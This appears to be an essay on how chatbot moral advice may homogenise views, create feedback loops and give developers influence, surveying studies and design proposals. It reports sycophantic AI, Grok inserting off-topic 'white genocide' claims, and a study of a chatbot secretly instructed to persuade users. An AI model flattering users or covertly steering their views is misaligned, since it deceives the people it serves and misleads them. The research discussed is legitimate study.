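Experiments on single pieces of advice give a rough idea of where chatbots might fall on this scale. In Wolff's everyday dilemmas, people who read opposite advice from an AI differed by 19 percentage points, about the gap expected if a fifth had followed the advice and the rest had ignored it. If all 101 voters consulted the same chatbot and a fifth followed it, the majority would be right about 87% of the time. But in the Social Market Foundation's survey, only about a fifth of British adults used chatbots for personal advice. If only that share of the voters consulted the chatbot, and a fifth of them followed it, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. On these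 numbers, shared error becomes a serious problem only if many more people consult chatbots, or if regular users rely on the advice much more than experiment participants do.

The example also overstates how often the group without AI would be right, because human errors are not independent. People who attend the same church or read the same newspaper tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 31 of the 101 voters already take their views from one preacher, who is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right only about 61% of the time. If those 31 people switched to the chatbot, the figure would rise to 80%. The effect of a shared AI advisor therefore depends heavily on what it replaces.

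A large group also judges well only if its members are right more often than not. If a shared prejudice left each voter right 45% of the time, the majority would be right about 16% of the time, and everyone would do better to follow the chatbot.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the question has a right answer. Without one, the percentages are meaningless, although people might still object to so many views coming from one source. The calculation also leaves out the arguments people have before they vote, in which one person with an unusual but good argument can persuade the other hundred. It therefore matters whether AI reduces the number of arguments people hear, as well as how it affects their votes.

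### Whether AI narrows the range of views

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence for two ways LLMs might make people think more alike. The models reproduce the dominant patterns in their training data, and people then converge because they rely on the same models.

There is good evidence that AI models' arguments are less varied than people's. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 essays that people wrote for New York Times debates with essays by five leading models on the same 195 questions. They counted an essay's main argument as unique if no other essay in the comparison made substantially the same one. They found that 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

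One debate question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced arguments for keeping up essential hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar. Other human writers discussed the religious meaning of purification or the futility of trying to control every detail of suburban life.

The gap probably overstates the difference between chatbots and ordinary people. The newspaper presumably invited its writers partly because they would disagree, and nine randomly chosen readers might have given more similar answers. The researchers also picked one representative argument for each model, which removed some of the variety in the models' arguments. Still, models from five companies agreed with one another very often, so a user who asks a rival chatbot for a second opinion may get the same answer.

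Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found a similar pattern in moral advice. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole and compared the commenters' verdicts and explanations with those of models from 2025 or earlier. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for the commenters' own top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'.

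The models' verdicts matched people's best when the commenters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the share of verdicts approving of the act differed between GPT models and people by an average of about 34 percentage points, compared with 25 across all dilemmas. The models often repeated the same verdict, usually that the act was acceptable. One model asked 30 times unsurprisingly gives less varied answers than 30 people do, and the same loss of variety occurs when 30 people take the same dilemma to one chatbot.

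Consulting models in different languages may not restore much variety in moral reasoning. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models' moral verdicts varied between languages, but that they mostly reasoned from the same frameworks, particularly utilitarianism, even in languages as different as Arabic, Chinese and Russian.

Uniform advice makes people's views more uniform only if they act on it. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,500 participants and 30 decision tasks, such as choosing how much money to give a stranger or contribute to a common pool. Participants said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the task with an AI before deciding, while others decided without one.

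The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, but it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected it to widen the gap. The effect did not clearly differ between moral tasks and the others. With an even more sycophantic version, people converged less but did not end up clearly further apart than people who had no AI.

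This result suggests that two commonly feared effects of AI advice partly cancel out. A chatbot preserves disagreement if it tells everyone they are right, and reduces it if it gives everyone the same information. The second effect was stronger in this experiment.

It is harder to say whether the convergence was bad. On tasks with correct answers, the AI made participants more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, so some converged on the truth. Nobody can check whether the same happened when participants decided how much to give a stranger. Participants also converged more when the AI gave a larger share of arguments against their leaning. If two people converge because each has heard the other side, they understand more reasons than before, even though their conclusions are more alike.

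Earlier research on creative writing gives a clearer example of AI helping individuals but harming the group. According to *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a whole less diverse.

### A loop between users and models

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this kind of narrowing could reinforce itself. Suppose many sellers tell a chatbot that small promises don't matter much. The company trains its next model on what users say, so the model picks up the opinion. When the sellers ask again, they hear their own view repeated and mistake it for independent confirmation. They then state the view more confidently, and those statements become training data for the next model.

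Qiu and colleagues describe this mathematically. One AI and its users try to estimate an unknown quantity, and the users talk only to the AI. The AI gives each user's reported belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and 1 means taking it at face value. With N participants in total, including the AI, the group settles on a false belief if

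(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough to bring the product above 1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. When the product is 1 or below, everyone's own observations eventually lead them to the truth.

This threshold, which looks alarmingly low, depends on the assumption that the AI's trust in each user does not fall as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If an AI with 100 users gave each of them a weight of 0.01, the condition would become λ₂ > 1, and users would have to give the AI's belief more weight than if they took it at face value. Real users also talk to one another, and newer models learn from sources other than their users. It is also unclear what the moral equivalent of repeatedly measuring an unknown quantity would be.

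The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 agents run by a small GPT model. The agents consulted an authority that had learned its views from them, and their views ended up near one extreme on all four topics. This shows that the loop can have this effect among LLMs, but it is weak evidence about people.

Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed conversations from a website through which 167,062 people used ChatGPT over a year. The moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less varied among people using GPT-4 but more varied among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after each of three model updates. The researchers do not know why this happened and call the evidence preliminary. Users may have started asking about different things.

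### Losing the ability to judge

Shared errors would be less dangerous if people could still notice when a chatbot was wrong. Moral deskilling is the loss of moral skills like this one through lack of practice. The idea comes from debates about factory work, where machines took over tasks that craftsmen had spent years learning. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argued that automated weapons could similarly erode the moral skills of professional soldiers.

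The argument applies to chatbots only if we assume that moral judgment is a skill, that people maintain it by working through everyday dilemmas, and that asking a chatbot replaces this practice. The first two assumptions are plausible, and Sliwa's comparison between applying moral concepts and reading X-rays supports them. The third is more doubtful. A seller who argues with a chatbot about the laptop may get more practice than one who takes the $300 without a thought. Zheng and colleagues also found that people who often sought moral advice elsewhere asked AI more, so for many people the chatbot may add to their moral discussions without replacing any.

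How people use the advice therefore matters. Landes and colleagues worry that AI could become a tool of "epistemic and moral atrophy". They think they found that people habitually accept any answer that seems good enough, which would give them very little practice in moral reasoning.

None of the experiments described so far measured whether people's unaided moral judgment got worse after months of using a chatbot. The nearest evidence is research on other kinds of work, cited by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which AI improved productivity in the short run but reduced longer-run gains. If moral judgment works similarly, even a small loss could matter. The majority's accuracy would fall from 98% to about 84% if each of the 101 independent voters were right 55% of the time instead of 60%.

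Leaving the final decision to a person may not prevent moral deskilling. Vallor thinks the risk to soldiers remains significant even if a human supervises an autonomous weapon and can step in. Similarly, a seller who has the last word but always accepts a chatbot's recommendation gets no practice in working out what to do.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, criticises Vallor's focus on individuals and argues that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do. A church whose members take their dilemmas to a chatbot might stop holding the discussions in which they used to hear one another's problems. The congregation might then become worse at noticing problems that many members share, even if each member judges as well as before. This possibility is as untested as individual deskilling, and a survey of individuals could easily miss it.

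### Power over the principles

A company can change a chatbot's moral advice by changing its instructions or its training. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* points out that this gives developers considerable power over users' moral judgments. Lyu and colleagues programmed chatbots that shifted people's answers to 20 dilemmas, and they ask who should decide which principles the models follow.

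In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed because the claims were out of place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether subtler persuasion would work.

Researchers built a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT or Claude and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fit naturally into a conversation. Another group used an unmodified version and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

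Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for payments of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point after the hidden persuasion, which could easily be chance, and by about 21 points after the open conversation.

The hidden campaign failed partly because basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation topics to encourage it, 40% of the people in this group never had a conversation that mentioned it. That doesn't fully explain the failure, because even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations for them, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks seem to persuade people much less than a sustained argument.

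This is reassuring about attempts to promote a particular policy in secret, but less so about moral advice, because a seller who asks whether to keep a promise has already raised the subject and wants an answer. A company that wanted its chatbot to put outcomes before promises could have it do so in every dilemma users brought, and the chatbot would not have to change the subject. Velez and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that a company's influence is greatest where people ask for its chatbot's opinion.

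Giving advice is different from having authority. A seller can ignore a chatbot's advice about an online sale, but an AI that ran the marketplace and could block the sale would have authority over the seller, even if it gave the same reasons. Some AI leaders disagreed publicly about AI authority in November 2026, after *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Rival executives criticised this view, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he favoured surrendering "human free will", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

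Widespread deference would blur the distinction between influence and authority without removing it. If nearly everyone followed one chatbot's advice, its developer could influence what a society condemns or permits without holding any office. But each user could still stop following the advice, and the society could change its mind without anyone's permission.

### What a society could gain

Many people have nobody suitable to ask about a moral problem. A friend may be asleep, too close to the people involved, or the person who caused the problem. A chatbot could give careful advice to people who would otherwise decide alone, and even mediocre advice might lead to a better decision than one made in a hurry.

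An AI advisor could also correct mistakes that people make by their own standards. Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of people who believe in equality but whose judgments are influenced by racist intuitions. They also note that people react more strongly to rare disasters than to frequent small losses of life, so an unfamiliar outbreak can prompt harsh quarantines while deadlier diseases attract less attention. An advisor that flagged such inconsistencies could help without telling anyone what to value. But it could also introduce inconsistencies of its own, as the models' bias towards inaction shows.

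The third possible benefit is exposure to unfamiliar arguments. When Kim and colleagues explicitly asked for varied essays, a typical model produced about half of the distinct main arguments that the human writers had made. Losing the other half would be serious for public debate, but a seller who had thought of only one argument would benefit considerably from hearing half of what a panel of writers might say. The same chatbot can therefore broaden each user's thinking and still narrow the debate, if its users would otherwise have thought of different arguments from one another.

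People who hear few opposing views may benefit most from AI advice. In the simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral LLM influenced opinion more in groups of similar people than in mixed ones. The researchers suggest that it introduced a perspective the similar groups lacked. They present this as a hypothesis for future research, and it has not been established in real communities.

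### Advisors designed for moral questions

Philosophers have proposed several designs that might keep these benefits and avoid some of the harms. Giubilini and Savulescu start from Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every nonmoral fact and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Their advisor would share some of these qualities but apply the user's own moral criteria. Many people cannot state their principles, so the advisor could ask what they think about various situations, work out rules from their answers, and store them.

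An advisor that applied each user's own values would reduce shared error, because people with different values would get different advice. Its developer would have less control over the moral principles it applies, but no less control over which facts it selects or how it interprets users' answers. Its main weakness is that it could help people act more consistently on bad values. A user who thinks promises to relatives don't count would get help breaking them. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that suggesting other ethical criteria would encourage users to develop morally, but a user could decline every suggestion.

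In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose a different system to counter ignorance, confusion and bias. It combines top-down and bottom-up approaches to building morality into AI, and they use kidney transplant allocation as a test case. The system might suit a hospital, which has to apply one policy to everyone, better than a person with a private dilemma.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, begin with objections to "exhaustive enhancement", in which machines make people's moral decisions for them. People disagree about which moral theory the machine should use, its designers might build in their own interests, and the machine could malfunction. Lara and Deckers also doubt that a machine could ever be a moral agent, because it lacks emotional sensitivity. They imagine a man cooking unfamiliar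 animals that look like mussels, one of which speaks to him, and they think a computer would keep treating the animals as mussels. This example is dated, since a current chatbot would very probably distinguish a speaking animal from a mussel.

Lara and Deckers's argument about moral progress has held up better. In the nineteenth century many people held views about slavery and the role of women that most people now reject. If everyone had obeyed a machine that applied the accepted values of the time, they argue, those values could not have changed, because progress depends on disagreement. Current chatbots are less rigid than the machine they had in mind, since companies retrain them and users can ask them to defend an unpopular view. But reformers' arguments often start out as minority views, which models tend to miss. When Kim and colleagues combined the varied essays of all five models,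 they recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several human writers had made but only 67.8% of those that only one had made.

Lara and Deckers would prefer an assistant that, like Socrates, helps people reason through dialogue. It might ask the laptop seller whether the uncle could fairly back out if he found a cheaper laptop, then what makes the seller's case different. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI would be more effective than human teaching only if it strengthened people's ability to decide for themselves and did not directly steer their behaviour. A researcher who had analysed the proposal told Nautilus that it was more promising than advisors that recommend actions, but that nobody had developed it commercially.

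Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels (2023) object that designers who want an oracle with the right answers assume that people already know much that they are still working out. They think this causes difficulties even for more modest assistants. Instead of a single Socratic AI, they propose several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition of moral wisdom, so that users would meet real disagreement. This addresses shared error more directly, because a single Socratic AI that asked everyone the same questions could also lead them all to overlook the same thing.

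In the voting example, independent mentors could make the majority more reliable. If the 101 voters divided themselves about equally among five mentors, each right 80% of the time and with independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. If the five mentors always agreed, the majority would be right 80% of the time. Mentors that ran on the same underlying model might differ in tone and in the quotations they used but still make the same errors.

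### Changing ordinary chatbots

Most people will probably keep using general chatbots, so smaller changes to those chatbots may matter more than a special-purpose advisor. The easiest change is telling users that the advice comes from an AI, but this did not reduce lying in the die-rolling experiment by Leib and colleagues.

Developers could instead train chatbots to decline moral questions. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* notes that this fails when the chatbot doesn't recognise a question as moral. A seller who asks only for help with an online listing might mention the uncle in passing, or not at all. Refusing would also take advice away from people who have nobody else to ask. It makes the most sense when people ask for a verdict on a question that divides thoughtful people, and the chatbot could still supply facts and arguments.

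Another option is to present several views. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that asking a model for variety helps but leaves large gaps. Russo and colleagues tried to fill such gaps using data on the values people mention in dilemmas on a given topic. Their method picks some of those values at random and instructs the model to reason from them. This brought the models' verdicts 64.3% closer to people's and made the values the models mentioned 13.1% more diverse.

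That method makes a large set of answers more varied, but each user may still see only one view. If a chatbot drew a different set of values for every conversation, one seller might hear about loyalty and another about financial prudence. Society would keep more of its variety of moral views, but each seller's advice would depend partly on luck. Showing both sets of values to both sellers would be fairer to them, though their conclusions might then converge.

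A chatbot could also ask questions before it answers, which might encourage people to weigh reasons for themselves, but the evidence is indirect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the number of questions the AI asked was unrelated to how far people with opposite leanings converged. However, the researchers did not randomly assign the number of questions, and convergence does not measure how well people reason. A better trial would randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives verdicts, then test months later how well they handle new dilemmas without help.

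Chatbots that disagree with users may do more to open their minds than chatbots that agree. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people talk to a chatbot that expressed opinions on social topics. People changed their opinions more when the chatbot consistently opposed their arguments than when it supported them. The researchers interpret this as greater openness to changing one's mind, but it could equally be deference to a confident opponent. People with a supportive chatbot were more likely to be agreeable in later conversations with others, so constant opposition might leave people less agreeable with each other than support would.

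Companies may hesitate to sell a chatbot that argues with customers, particularly since Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred one that took their side. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more encouraging because their participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which suggests that users want a limited amount of approval. A chatbot could probably tell the laptop seller what the uncle might say about the broken promise without driving the seller away.
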